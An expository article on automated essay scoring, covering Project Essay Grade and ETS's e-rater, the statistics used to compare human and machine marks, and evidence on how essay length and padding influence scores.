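# Essay length as a predictor of human and automated essay scores

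## How timed essays are scored and how scores are compared

Automated essay scoring is the use of software to mark essays, usually after developers have fitted it to marks from human readers. The American educational psychologist Ellis Page produced the first such program in 1966, and several companies now sell later versions of it and competing programs to testing programmes and schools. On timed writing tests, longer essays get higher marks from both people and software. Researchers disagree about why. Students who write longer essays may have more to say and develop it better. Or readers may be rewarding length itself, in which case software fitted to their marks does too, and students who find this out can pad their essays. The same doubt now applies to language models that grade essays and to the models that developers use to score the output of other AI systems.

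### Two readers and a rubric

Most of the evidence comes from timed impromptu essays, in which students have a short fixed time to answer a question they have not seen before. The SAT, an American college admission test, had a 25-minute essay of this kind from March 2005. According to *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, a study by College Board researchers Kobrin, Deng and Shaw, each essay question came with a short passage and asked the student to take a position on an issue and support it with reasons and examples. The College Board, which runs the test, first tried every question on at least 300 students. Experienced teachers read those trial essays to see whether readers could score them reliably and whether the question separated better writers from poorer ones.

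In the real test, two trained readers each gave the essay a holistic score, a single mark for its overall quality. They used a rubric that described essays at each level from 1 to 6, and gave 0 to blank, off-topic or illegible papers. Readers had to consider the point of view, reasoning, choice of evidence, organisation, precision of language and a few other qualities, but length was not among them. The College Board added the two marks to get a total between 2 and 12. If the marks differed by more than one point, an expert reader resolved the difference by giving a mark that counted double.

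Other large tests follow much the same pattern. In Texas's state school tests, readers score ideas and conventions separately, but there too an expert steps in when two readers' scores differ by more than a point, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*.

Readers need a lot of training to agree even this well. *What We Do*, a page from Measurement Incorporated, which hand-scores tens of millions of student responses a year, describes the usual steps. New readers study the rubric alongside "anchor" essays that define what each mark means, practise with feedback, and then have to pass a qualifying round. During live scoring, supervisors re-read a sample, and the system removes readers who fall below its standards. Much of this monitoring relies on agreement, so it can detect a reader with eccentric standards but not a preference that all the readers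 share, which could include a preference for long essays.

*Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) lists other faults in human marking: some readers are consistently harsh, some avoid the highest and lowest scores, standards drift over time, and a good impression of one characteristic can spread to the whole essay (the "halo effect"). Human marking is also expensive. Zhang's employer, the Educational Testing Service (ETS), runs the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. More than 655,000 people took it in 2012 and wrote two essays each, so ETS had over 1.3 million essays to mark.

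### How scoring software is built

The standard recipe appears in Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, a description of ETS's own program. The developer collects a few hundred essays on one question, each already marked by as many readers as possible. A program turns every essay into a row of numbers, called features: errors per word, average word length, and so on. A statistical procedure, in the simplest case linear regression, then finds the weights that bring the features closest to the readers' marks:

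$$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted mark, $x_1$ to $x_k$ are the essay's features, and $b_0$ to $b_k$ are the fitted weights. To score a new essay, the program computes the same features and applies the same weights, which doesn't require understanding the text.

E-rater V.2 departs from the recipe in some ways. It uses only ten features, it can apply one set of weights to every question in a testing programme, and experts can set those weights by judgement. Attali and Burstein also divided the error counts by the number of words, because raw counts rise with length. They rescaled the output to match the average and spread of a single human reader's marks, because regression predictions tend to bunch towards the middle of the scale.

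Four products recur in the research.

| Product | Owner | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Project Essay Grade (PEG) | Measurement Incorporated, which acquired it from Page and his associates in 2003 | State tests and classroom practice |
| e-rater | ETS | The business-school test GMAT from 1999, later the GRE and the English-language test TOEFL; classroom feedback through Criterion |
| IntelliMetric | Vantage Learning | Classroom feedback through MY Access! |
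| Intelligent Essay Assessor | Pearson | Classroom feedback through WriteToLearn |

Automated scoring systems differ considerably in how they work. The Intelligent Essay Assessor relies on latent semantic analysis, a statistical technique that summarises which words tend to occur together across documents. IntelliMetric uses hundreds of features that its owner has not disclosed, and Attali and Burstein describe PEG's features as mostly undisclosed too, so it is hard for outsiders to find out how much of a mark comes from length. Measurement Incorporated has since changed PEG, which now combines hundreds of hand-designed features with others taken from language models.

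Testing programmes also differ in how much they rely on automated scores. According to Zhang, ETS used e-rater as the only grader in its online practice test for the TOEFL. The TOEFL itself combined e-rater's score with a human score, and the GRE used e-rater only to check the human score. In 2013, Zhang thought the technology was not mature enough to be the only scorer on tests with serious consequences.

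Texas has since moved towards scoring by machine alone. In spring 2024 it ran 9.7 million written answers, about 3.2 million of them essays, through an engine built by Cambium Assessment. For essays, one model predicts the first human reader's score, another predicts the second reader's, and the engine adds the two. People re-marked a random sample, along with answers that looked unusual or were scored with low confidence. The engine alone scored about 72% of all the answers, according to the Texas Education Agency.

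### Comparing two sets of marks

The correlation, written *r*, is the most common statistic for comparing two readers' scores, a reader's scores with a program's, or scores with word counts. It measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and ranges from −1 (all the points lie on a falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (all the points lie on a rising line). Squaring *r* gives the variance explained, the share of the spread in one quantity that the other accounts for.

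The share of the variance in marks that word count explains is the square of their correlation, so it is 36% at *r* = 0.6 and 49% at *r* = 0.7. The typical prediction error falls by a smaller proportion, to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the standard deviation of the marks. If that standard deviation is one point, guessing the average mark for every essay misses by about a point. Using each essay's length reduces the typical error to 0.8 points when *r* is 0.6 and 0.71 when *r* is 0.7. Kobrin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 for the SAT essay, so length was a strong predictor there but left most of the variance in scores unexplained.

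Two sets of scores can correlate perfectly without ever agreeing, as when a grader gives every essay exactly two points less than the readers do. For this reason, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat correlation as a measure of association and give priority to measures of agreement in their synthesis of 65 studies, *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*.

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the percentage of essays on which two graders give the same score. Adjacent agreement is the percentage on which they differ by one point, and publications often add the two together and report agreement "within one point". The combined figure makes both human and automated graders look more consistent than they are. For example, if readers give 80% of essays a 3, 4 or 5, a program that gives every essay a 4 is within one point 80% of the time.

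Quadratic weighted kappa deals with both problems. It corrects for the agreement that chance would produce, and it penalises large disagreements much more than small ones:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

The letters *i* and *j* stand for the marks given by the first and second grader, and *N* is the number of marks on the scale. $O_{ij}$ is the observed share of essays that got *i* from the first grader and *j* from the second. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the two graders' marks were independent, which is the share of essays that the first grader marks *i* multiplied by the share that the second marks *j*. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the penalty for disagreement. On a six-point scale, it is 1/25 when the marks differ by one point and 1 when they differ by five. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for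 chance agreement, so the program that gives every essay a 4 gets 0.

A little algebra turns the formula into one that shows how kappa depends on correlation:

$$\kappa = \frac{2\,r\,s_1 s_2}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + (m_1 - m_2)^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two graders' average marks and $s_1$ and $s_2$ their standard deviations. When the averages and the spreads match, kappa simply equals *r*. This matters for length. Take a length-only grader, a rule that looks at nothing but the number of words. If word count correlates with the readers' marks at 0.6, then rescaling it to their average and spread yields a kappa of about 0.6, give or take what rounding to whole marks does. Unstretched regression output with the same correlation would get only 0.53, because its marks bunch in the middle.

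Texas requires a kappa of at least 0.70 on total essay scores. For single marks, it instead flags an engine whose kappa with the readers is more than 0.10 below the readers' kappa with each other. The verbal labels for kappa vary between papers. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) calls agreement "substantial" above 0.70, while *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) starts the same label at 0.60 and warns that kappa is sensitive to the scale and the distribution of marks. Comparing a kappa of 0.75 on one test with 0.70 on another may therefore be a poor way to judge which grader is better.

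Readers are inconsistent in ways no program can predict, which also limits how closely a program's scores can match a reader's. Attali and Burstein set this limit at the level of agreement between two readers, which seems too low. If each reader's mark is a shared judgement plus independent error, a program that captured the shared judgement perfectly would correlate with one reader at the square root of the correlation between two readers, or 0.84 when that correlation is 0.70. Their own results fit this higher limit better, because e-rater agreed with the second reader at least as well as the first reader did on nearly every test they examined. A program can therefore agree with a reader more closely than another reader does just by being more consistent, without judging writing any better.

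### Constructs and proxies

A test's construct is the ability it is meant to measure, which here is writing ability. A feature that affects scores but is not part of that ability is construct-irrelevant. Handwriting is a fairly clear example, at least if writing means composition. Length is much harder to classify, because developing an argument takes words.

Software cannot measure qualities of writing such as fluency or diction directly, so it uses countable features as proxies. Page called the qualities "trins" and their measurable approximations "proxes". A proxy works only as long as it correlates with the quality it stands for in the essays being scored. ETS saw this correlation fail when it ran AI-generated essays through e-rater. The developers had trained the program on human essays, in which strong language usually goes with strong writing overall. The AI essays had polished language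 even where the ideas were limited, and e-rater gave them higher marks than human readers did.

Testing companies judge scoring software largely by how closely its scores match those of human readers. They therefore favour the program that best captures the features readers respond to, whether or not those features are part of good writing, and length is the easiest of them to count.

Although they were describing their own employer's product, Attali and Burstein acknowledged that a grader that considers only essay length can reach agreement rates almost as good as those of human readers. They wrote, "Clearly, such a system is not valid," and wanted scores compared with other evidence of how well the same students write. In 2006 they could find only two studies that had done this. In one, IntelliMetric's scores correlated with multiple-choice writing tests and teachers' judgements about as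 well as human scores did. In the other, e-rater's scores correlated somewhat less well with outside indicators of writing than human scores did.

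## Project Essay Grade and the first attempts to fool e-rater, 1966 to 2001

### Page's thirty features

Ellis Page, who had taught high school English before he became a researcher, started Project Essay Grade (PEG) because of the grading workload teachers faced. In a chapter for Shermis and Burstein's *Automated Essay Scoring* (2003), he recalled that one assignment could leave a high school teacher with 150 papers to grade, which he thought discouraged teachers from assigning more writing. The project began at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. The College Board, which was then grading hundreds of thousands of essays a year by hand, paid for the pilot work.

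Page's *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, from 1967, illustrates his distinction between trins, the qualities that matter to a human judge, and proxes, their countable stand-ins. For the trin of apt word choice, the prox might be the proportion of uncommon words, which a program can find by checking each word against a stored list of common ones. Page accepted that the link is loose, since a student can use rare words badly. He first aimed to reproduce teachers' marks, without much concern for how the teachers arrived at them, and left what he called the "true" analysis of an essay for later.

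For the first trial, at least four teachers independently judged the overall quality of 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12 at an American high school. Page's team then thought of features that might go with the teachers' judgements and that they could feasibly program. Typists copied the essays onto punched cards, an IBM 7040 computed 30 features for each essay, and a standard regression program found the weights that best predicted the teachers' combined judgement. Many of the features were counts of small things, such as dashes, apostrophes and question marks. These seven contributed most:

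| Feature | Correlation with teachers' marks | Weight | Correlation × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of word lengths | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Essay length in words | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Average word length | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Words on a list of common words | −0.48 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| Commas | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Spelling errors | −0.21 | −0.13 | 0.03 |
| Prepositions | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

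A feature's weight is how many standard deviations the predicted mark rises when that feature rises by one standard deviation and the other 29 features stay the same. Length had the largest weight, although four other features correlated more strongly with the teachers' marks. Three of those four measure much the same thing, the use of long and unusual words, so the regression divided the weight among them, while length overlapped less with the other features.

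The last column of the table gives a rough idea of how much of PEG's success came from length. In a regression of this kind, the products of weight and correlation add up to the variance explained:

$$R^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{30} \beta_j r_j$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the weight of feature *j* and $r_j$ is its correlation with the marks. Page's 30 products add up to 0.50, and length contributes 0.10, about a fifth of the total. There are other ways to divide the credit, and this one may understate length's share, because longer essays also have more commas and prepositions unless the program adjusts for length. Even so, PEG clearly did more than count words. The correlation between length and marks was 0.32, only about half of what Kobrin and colleagues later found for the SAT essay.

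Page wrote that his program transformed its counts "in a number of simple ways" before the regression, but he did not specify the transformation for length. That choice affects how much a writer could gain by padding an essay. With the plain word count, the thousandth word adds as much to the score as the hundredth, but with a root of the count, each extra word adds less than the one before. Doubling an essay's length, for instance, raises the fourth root of its word count by only 19%.

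The predicted marks correlated with the teachers' combined judgement at 0.71. Because thirty weights fitted to 272 essays will pick up some chance patterns in the sample, Page also fitted the weights to half the essays and used them to score the other 138. On those essays, PEG correlated with individual teachers at between 0.48 and 0.53, with an average of 0.50, while the teachers correlated with each other at between 0.44 and 0.61, with an average of 0.55. PEG was therefore slightly worse than a typical teacher at predicting another teacher's mark, though Page printed the results in a table headed "Which One is the Computer?" and called the five judges indistinguishable. Matching the teachers was a low standard, since the marks of any two typically had only about 30% of their variance in common.

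Page also wanted to answer critics who thought a computer would fail at judging originality. In 1966 he had 32 English teachers rate 256 essays for ideas, organisation, style, mechanics and creativity, with eight teachers rating each essay, and he tried to predict all five ratings from the same 30 features. Creativity came out at 0.71, slightly better than mechanics at 0.69, and he took this as a point in the computer's favour. It seems more likely that the teachers were not rating creativity separately, because counts of commas and long words don't measure originality. In his 2003 chapter Page observed that such ratings correlate highly and that many judges give much the same overall opinion under each heading.

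### The objection that PEG was easy to con

PEG went into what Page called "sleep mode" in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely because schools had no practical way to get essays into a computer. It returned in the 1990s with a blind trial on essays from Praxis, a set of tests for people who want to teach. Page's team fitted the program to 1,014 of the 1,314 essays ETS supplied and predicted the marks of the other 300. *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2000) gives the median correlations as 0.72 between the program and a human reader and 0.65 between two human readers. When Education Week (1995) reported on the trial, its example of a prox was the tendency of raters to give longer essays higher scores, so anyone who read the article could have acted on it.

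Beigman Klebanov and Madnani (2020) recount in *Automated Evaluation of Writing* that Page had already raised the objection in 1966 that such a program might be "easy to con". His description of PEG gave grounds for this objection. He wrote in 1967 that his programs largely ignored order and sequence, so putting an essay's sentences in a random order would have changed its mark very little. Repeating the entire essay would have left the average and spread of its word lengths unchanged while doubling the feature with the largest weight. Some penalties might also have grown, because the second copy would repeat the spelling errors.

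Page answered in 2003 that a typical PEG model had 30 to 40 variables, that coaching a writer on all of them at once would be hard, and that a writer who had mastered them all would probably be a good writer. But a student only needs to write as usual and then raise one variable with a large weight, and length is the easiest to raise.

Page gave a better answer about playful or hostile students. He acknowledged that the Praxis research covered only essays written in good faith by people who wanted a good score. PEG had a routine that looked for common vulgarities, and he thought its many variables could flag other bizarre essays for a person to read, although nobody had shown that it could catch them all. He considered the question moot for the time being, because in most high-stakes uses at least one person also read every essay.

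Critics said that PEG counted the wrong things. Page replied that testing programmes judge human readers by how well their scores correlate with other readers' scores, and that PEG should be judged the same way. This is reasonable as long as people write the way they did in the sample, but a correlation calculated on sincere essays, however many, can't show how PEG would score insincere ones. Researchers who later used PEG to place students in college writing courses found high correlations with human readers, but conceded that a good writer could fool the program with a nonsensical essay. The concession appears in the bibliography of *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by the National Council of Teachers of English opposing machine scoring.

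### E-rater on the GMAT

ETS was developing its own scoring software by then. *Scoring Essays Automatically Using Surface Features* (Kaplan, Wolff and colleagues, 1998) lists essay length first among these features and reproduces Page's results on the Praxis essays with a surface-feature model. For e-rater, however, ETS wanted features that matched what readers are supposed to look for.

E-rater began scoring GMAT essays in February 1999. Until then, two people marked each essay on a six-point scale, and a third settled any difference of more than one point. Burstein, Leacock and Swartz report in *Automated Evaluation of Essays and Short Answers* that e-rater replaced one of the two readers and the rule about differences stayed the same. By 2001 the program had scored over 750,000 GMAT essays. It differed from the human reader by more than a point on fewer than 3% of them, about as often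 as two human readers did.

The arrangement also limited how much a writer could gain by fooling e-rater. If a padded essay got a 6 from e-rater and a 2 from the human reader, a second person would read it. An inflated e-rater score could stand without a second human reading only if it was within a point of the human score, and if the final score was the average of the two, it could add at most half a point.

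The first version of e-rater could extract 50 to 60 features from an essay, according to Powers and colleagues. For each essay question, a stepwise regression, which adds features one at a time for as long as they improve the prediction, kept the 8 to 12 that best predicted readers' scores. The ideal training sample was small, at 265 essays: 15 that readers had given a 1, and 50 at each of the other five marks. The features belonged to three classes:

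- **Structure.** A parser, which is a program that works out the grammar of each sentence, identified infinitive, complement and subordinate clauses. E-rater also looked at the number of auxiliary verbs such as "would" and "might".
- **Organisation.** The program searched for cue words and phrases, such as "in conclusion" or "however", and used them to mark where each argument began and how it developed.
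- **Content.** E-rater compared the essay's vocabulary with that of essays that readers had already marked, on the assumption that good essays resemble other good essays.

Word count is not on this list, but it could still affect the score indirectly. A longer essay has room for more subordinate clauses, auxiliary verbs and cue words, so length raised any plain count of these that e-rater used.

The content measure worked differently. E-rater turned each essay into a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each word, based on how often the word appeared. It then found the six training essays whose vectors were closest and averaged their marks, giving more weight to some than to others. The measure of closeness was the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

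$$\cos(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{\lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{b} \rVert}$$

Suppose a student writes three decent paragraphs and pastes them in four more times. Every word appears five times as often, so $\mathbf{a}$ becomes $5\mathbf{a}$. The factor of 5 cancels, leaving the cosine unchanged. (E-rater converted the frequencies into weights first, so the cosine may not have stayed exactly the same.) The program also scored the content of each argument separately and averaged the scores, and five copies of an argument have the same average as one. But the essay has five times as many subordinate clauses and cue words. The published description of these modules therefore gives some reason to expect a reward for repetition and no reason to expect a penalty.

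### Stumping e-rater

ETS was also considering e-rater for the GRE, and its researchers decided to find out how badly the program could go wrong. For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited writing experts to trick it. They later summarised the study for Wendler and Bridgeman's *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (2014), a collection of ETS research.

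Twenty-seven people took part, including students, professors of linguistics, ETS's own specialists in writing assessment and the coordinator of a university language centre. ETS told them about the software's general approach, the specific techniques it used and the cue words it looked for. They also got information about the GRE writing test, which had an "issue" task that asked for a position on a general question and an "argument" task that asked for a critique of somebody else's reasoning.

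Each writer received two essay questions from a pool of four. For each question, the writer was asked to produce one essay that would score higher than it deserved and another that would score lower, and to explain why they expected this. Not everyone wrote all four essays, and ETS ended up with 63. Two trained readers scored every essay with the usual GRE rubric. They knew the study's general purpose but not what each writer had intended. The researchers then compared e-rater's score with the average of the two readers' scores.

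The readers agreed with each other about as well as readers normally do. E-rater's agreement with them collapsed:

| | Reader and reader | E-rater and reader |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 52% | about 34% |
| Within one point | 92% | about 65% |
| Correlation | 0.82 | 0.42 and 0.37 |

On ordinary GRE essays, the same team had found e-rater within a point of human readers 93% of the time. On the trick essays, e-rater's scores accounted for less than a fifth of the variance in either reader's scores, while one reader's scores accounted for about two thirds of the variance in the other's.

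The writers were much better at raising the score than at lowering it. They expected 30 of the essays to score too high and 24 to score too low, and made no prediction for the other nine.

| Gap between e-rater and the readers' average, in the predicted direction | Essays meant to score too high | Essays meant to score too low |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points or more | 3 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 points | 5 | 3 |
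| 1 to 1½ points | 12 | 3 |
| Half a point | 6 | 4 |
| No gap, or a gap the other way | 4 | 14 |

The writers therefore got e-rater to overrate 26 of the 30 essays meant to score too high and to underrate 10 of the 24 meant to score too low. The first figure probably exaggerates how easy e-rater was to fool, because this version of the program rarely gave very high or very low scores. Writers who wanted an essay overrated had to write something that people would mark down, and a program that tends towards the middle of the scale will overrate almost any bad essay, whether or not the trick in it works. That could explain many of the gaps of a point or less, but it can't easily explain the eight essays that e-rater overrated by two points or more.

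Repetition produced the largest gaps between e-rater's scores and the readers' scores. One strategy was to repeat the same set of paragraphs several times. Another was to repeat a single paragraph, changing the first sentence slightly, substituting a few key words and reordering the remaining sentences. Wendler and Bridgeman do not give the number of copies or the scores of individual essays, but NCTE reports that essays that repeated whole paragraphs were among those that got a 6, the highest score, from e-rater and very low scores from the readers. Any reader would notice the repetition, but by e-rater's measures a repeated essay was long, had many clauses and cue words, and used good vocabulary.

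Other writers got inflated scores by rambling, reasoning badly or missing the point while still using plenty of relevant words and complex sentences. On the argument task, some simply agreed with the passage they were supposed to criticise. These essays are more worrying than the repeated ones in one respect, because weak students write like this without trying to trick anyone. The essays that e-rater underrated tended to have subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions.

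It is unclear how far these results carry over to real tests. The writers were mostly experts and knew more about the program than a typical student would. The readers knew the study was meant to challenge e-rater, which may have made them stricter with anything odd. But pasting a paragraph takes no expertise, and the writers apparently had only a description of e-rater to work from, whereas a student using Criterion, ETS's classroom service, could see e-rater's score within seconds and try again. FairTest, an American group that campaigns against the misuse of standardised tests, describes one such case in *Testing Computerized Writing Exams (expanded)*. A student in Virginia repeated the sentence "I just wanted to see if this computer program worked" over and over in the opening paragraph of an essay, and an ETS scoring system gave the essay a 4, the highest mark available. This is a single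 undated anecdote about the son of a local testing critic, and the other seven paragraphs may have been good.

### What ETS changed

Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might score essays inaccurately if a high-stakes test used it alone. NCTE summarised this more bluntly as a finding that nobody should use e-rater without human scorers. On either reading, the study supports the GMAT's practice of having a person read every essay and counts against Criterion's use of e-rater alone, although less depended on Criterion's scores.

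In 2001, Criterion already had advisories to flag essays that were too brief, seemed off topic or were overly repetitive. But Burstein and colleagues describe these advisories as completely independent of the score. A student who pasted the same paragraph ten times might be advised to use more synonyms, but the advisory would not lower the score.

Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) report in *Stumping e-rater*, their chapter in the GRE collection, that later versions of e-rater flag essays with this kind of repetition and send them to human readers without scoring them. ETS also added filters for essays that share little vocabulary with the question and for essays of unsuitable length. After the GRE began using e-rater in 2008 to check the human score, another reader scored the essay whenever the human score differed from e-rater's rounded score.

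Before that launch, ETS tested the advisories on more than 750,000 GRE essays from 2006 and 2007. Together, the flags for repetition, irrelevance, length and an excessive number of problems caught 96% of the issue essays and 93% of the argument essays that human readers had scored 0. The flags therefore worked well on blank, off-topic and similarly poor answers, but the test is weaker evidence about padding, because a padded essay may score above 0.

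E-rater's length flag had traditionally rejected essays of more than 800 words, including a substantial number in the GRE data. Most of those had between 800 and 1,000 words, and many were excellent. In that range, 35% of the issue essays and 74% of the argument essays had received a 6. ETS raised the limit to 1,000 words.

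## How much e-rater measured beyond length, 2004 to 2008

The trick essays of 2001 could not show what e-rater measured in ordinary essays, because few students paste the same paragraph five times. Burstein and Chodorow explain in *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers* that e-rater's developers deliberately left direct measures of length out of the first version, although length correlates highly with readers' marks. On 270 essays from the Test of Written English, e-rater's scores correlated with readers' marks at 0.75, higher than the 0.69 correlation between two readers' marks. But many of e-rater's features rose with length, so it could have reached 0.75 largely by rewarding long essays.

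### What a program adds to a word count

In *Beyond Essay Length*, Chodorow and Burstein (2004) used TOEFL essays to test how much of the variance in readers' marks e-rater could explain beyond what length predicts.

The usual way to answer such a question has two steps. First, a regression predicts the readers' marks from word count alone. It often includes the square of the word count as well, because going from 100 to 200 words tends to raise a mark more than going from 400 to 500, and a straight line cannot bend. Then the program's score goes in as a further predictor, and the rise in variance explained is the program's own contribution:

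$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{length and program}} - R^2_{\text{length}}$$

If a program's scores were only a disguised word count, the rise would be zero, however well they correlated with the readers' marks.

Chodorow and Burstein found that the 1999 version of e-rater explained little of the variance in readers' marks beyond what length could predict. The 2001 version did significantly better and depended less on length, because it relied more on topical content and on the complexity and diversity of vocabulary. They also compared test takers whose first languages were Spanish, Arabic and Japanese. When they controlled for length, readers' marks and the 2001 version's scores still showed the same pattern of differences between these groups, so the program was not simply favouring whichever group wrote most. According to a later review by Barkaoui and Woodworth, Chodorow and Burstein also found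 that readers responded to characteristics of the writing that the program did not detect.

A study of American schoolchildren makes it possible to put sizes on the gain for slightly later versions. Ben-Simon and Bennett (2007), in *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, used essays by 1,255 eighth-graders who had each answered two questions on a computer in 2002, one informative and one persuasive. The essays came from a trial for the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US government survey of what pupils can do. Ben-Simon and Bennett trained several versions of e-rater on 250 of the students and tested them on the other 1,005. They did not calculate the rise in variance explained, but they give the three correlations it requires. If $r_{yl}$ is the correlation between marks and length, $r_{ye}$ between marks and e-rater's scores, and $r_{le}$ between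 length and e-rater's scores, then

$$R^2_{\text{length and program}} = \frac{r_{yl}^2 + r_{ye}^2 - 2\,r_{yl}\,r_{ye}\,r_{le}}{1 - r_{le}^2}$$

Their figures give these results:

| Predictors of one reader's marks | Informative question | Persuasive question |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | 32% | 44% |
| E-rater 1.3 | 44% | 48% |
| Word count and e-rater 1.3 | 45% | 51% |
| E-rater 2.1 | 45% | 52% |
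| Word count and e-rater 2.1 | 45% | 53% |

Adding the score from the older e-rater, version 1.3, to word count improved prediction by about 13 percentage points on one question and 7 on the other. With version 2.1, the gains were about 13 and 9 points. Adding word count to e-rater's score improved prediction by three points at most, because the score already contained nearly everything that length could predict.

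These gains probably underestimate what e-rater measured beyond length. Putting length first credits it with everything it shares with the other features. If better writers use richer vocabulary and also write more, the overlap counts as length. Still, much was left to explain. On the essays that two people marked, one reader's marks accounted for 61% of the variance in the other's on the informative question and 76% on the persuasive one.

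### How length entered the features of version 2

ETS replaced the original e-rater in 2003. The early releases of version 2 used twelve features, including the number of words. The version that Attali and Burstein described in 2006 dropped the word count and a measure of repeated words, leaving ten. Attali and Burstein wanted features that were relatively independent of length.

| Features | What e-rater calculated | How length could still matter |
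|---|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics, style | Errors per word, after adding one error to each count | Longer essays with few errors look cleaner |
| Organisation | Structural elements found, compared with a full five-paragraph essay | Longer essays have room for more elements |
| Development | Average length of those elements | Directly |
| Vocabulary level, word length | Averages over the essay's words | Very little |
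| Two measures of topical vocabulary | Similarity to the words in essays that readers had already marked | Very little |

Dividing errors by words removes most of the effect of length from the first four features. Many essays had no errors of a given type, so the error rates bunched at zero and were awkward to use in a regression. Attali and Burstein therefore added one to every error count before dividing by the number of words, and then took the logarithm. They point out that the shorter of two error-free essays gets the higher error rate. For example, an error-free essay of 200 words has a rate of 1/200, while one of 400 words has a rate of 1/400.

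Doubling the length of an essay without usage errors would have improved its logged usage measure by about one standard deviation. The logarithms of 1/200 and 1/400 differ by 0.69, and Lee, Gentile and Kantor (2008), in *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL® CBT Essays*, found that the measure had a standard deviation of just under 0.7 when they ran version 2.0 on 930 TOEFL essays. The effect shrinks quickly as errors accumulate. If an essay of 200 words with five errors becomes one of 400 words with ten, the logarithm changes by only 0.09. But the TOEFL essays averaged about one usage error at most, so many of them had few enough errors for length to help.

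The topical features might have balanced this by rewarding relevant content, but on average they had only 15% of the total weight. Even on the GMAT's argument task, where content might be expected to matter more, the other features had more than 70%. Attali and Burstein concluded that the specific words in an essay add little once a program measures structure well, but that conclusion depends on what the structure features measured.

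### Organisation multiplied by development

E-rater measured structure by dividing each essay into discourse elements: introductory material, a thesis, main points, supporting ideas and a conclusion. The developers had trained this part of the software on essays annotated by people. The organisation measure depended on how many of the expected elements the essay contained, and the development measure was the average length of its elements.

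Suppose an essay has *n* elements with an average length of *L* words. If every word belongs to an element, the total number of words *W* is

$$W = n \times L$$

An essay with five elements of 60 words each has 300 words. If the student pads each element to 80 words, the essay grows to 400. Organisation stays at five, while development rises from 60 to 80, in proportion to the word count. Neither measure depends on whether the extra words add content. If the student instead adds two more 60-word elements, the essay grows to 420 words and organisation rises from five to seven.

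E-rater added its weighted features together, whereas word count is a product. This makes less difference than it might seem, because logarithms turn the product into a sum:

$$\log W = \log n + \log L$$

A weighted sum of organisation and development will therefore tend to follow length, even though neither feature is a word count. In Attali and Burstein's results, development alone correlated only weakly with readers' marks, yet organisation and development generally had the largest weights in the regression. One would expect this if readers' marks follow length, because the number of elements is a poor guide to length unless their size is also known. The weights could also mean that readers value well-developed points, and the regression results are consistent with both explanations.

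The identity breaks down in long essays because organisation had a ceiling. E-rater compared each essay with a minimal five-paragraph essay, which had an introduction, three main points with support for each, and a conclusion. These make eight elements, and a fourth main point earned no further credit. Suppose an essay has all eight elements at 60 words each, or 480 words in total. If the student adds a fourth main point and its support, also at 60 words each, the essay reaches 600 words, but organisation doesn't change and development, the average length of an element, stays at 60. If the student instead pads the existing eight elements with 120 more words, development rises to 75. Attali and Burstein do not mention a ceiling on development.

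Most of the TOEFL essays were probably too short for the ceiling to matter much. Lee and colleagues report averages that allow a rough check of the identity. On the first question, essays averaged 3.4 elements below the optimum and 42.5 words per element. If the optimum was eight, the average essay had 4.6 elements, which implies about 196 words (4.6 × 42.5). The actual average was 208. For the second question, the same calculation gives 185 words, and the actual average was 215. The product of two averages need not equal the average of the products, so some discrepancy is expected.

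In *A Developmental Writing Scale*, the ETS researchers Attali and Powers (2008) used e-rater's features to study how writing develops between the 4th and 12th grades and whether one scale could cover all those years. According to Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, they found that organisation and development correlated so strongly with the number of words that they could replace both with word count. Perelman is an MIT critic of automated scoring who later helped to produce nonsense essays that exploited e-rater's features. He took the finding as evidence that e-rater equated development with verbiage, and objected that a string of rambling sentences does not develop an idea.

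His objection is right about what the software calculated. Development could still have some value as a proxy, because students who explain their points properly need more words, but it could not distinguish these students from the ones who padded their essays.

### Weights chosen by writing experts

Version 2 let people set the weights by judgement, so ETS could in principle have reduced the influence of length. Ben-Simon and Bennett tried setting weights this way with the NAEP essays. They recruited two five-member committees of classroom teachers, state education staff and academics, and asked each member to divide 100 points among e-rater's five groups of features.

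The two committees largely agreed before their members knew how e-rater measured anything. They gave about two thirds of the points to organisation, development and topical content. The first committee gave word count 11 points, and the second gave it 4 or 5. Some members remarked that the NAEP rubric did not explicitly mention length. The first committee then saw e-rater's usual weights and raised its figure for word count to 19, although individual members' choices ranged from 10 to 40. The second committee did not see those weights and ended at 2.

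E-rater's own weight for word count was 30%. Regression set only the weights of the other eleven features, though Ben-Simon and Bennett group the 30% with the "empirical" weights. It was a common default at ETS, which often fixed the weight by judgement to keep length from having too much influence. That suggests that if regression had set this weight too, to best predict readers' marks, it would sometimes have been larger.

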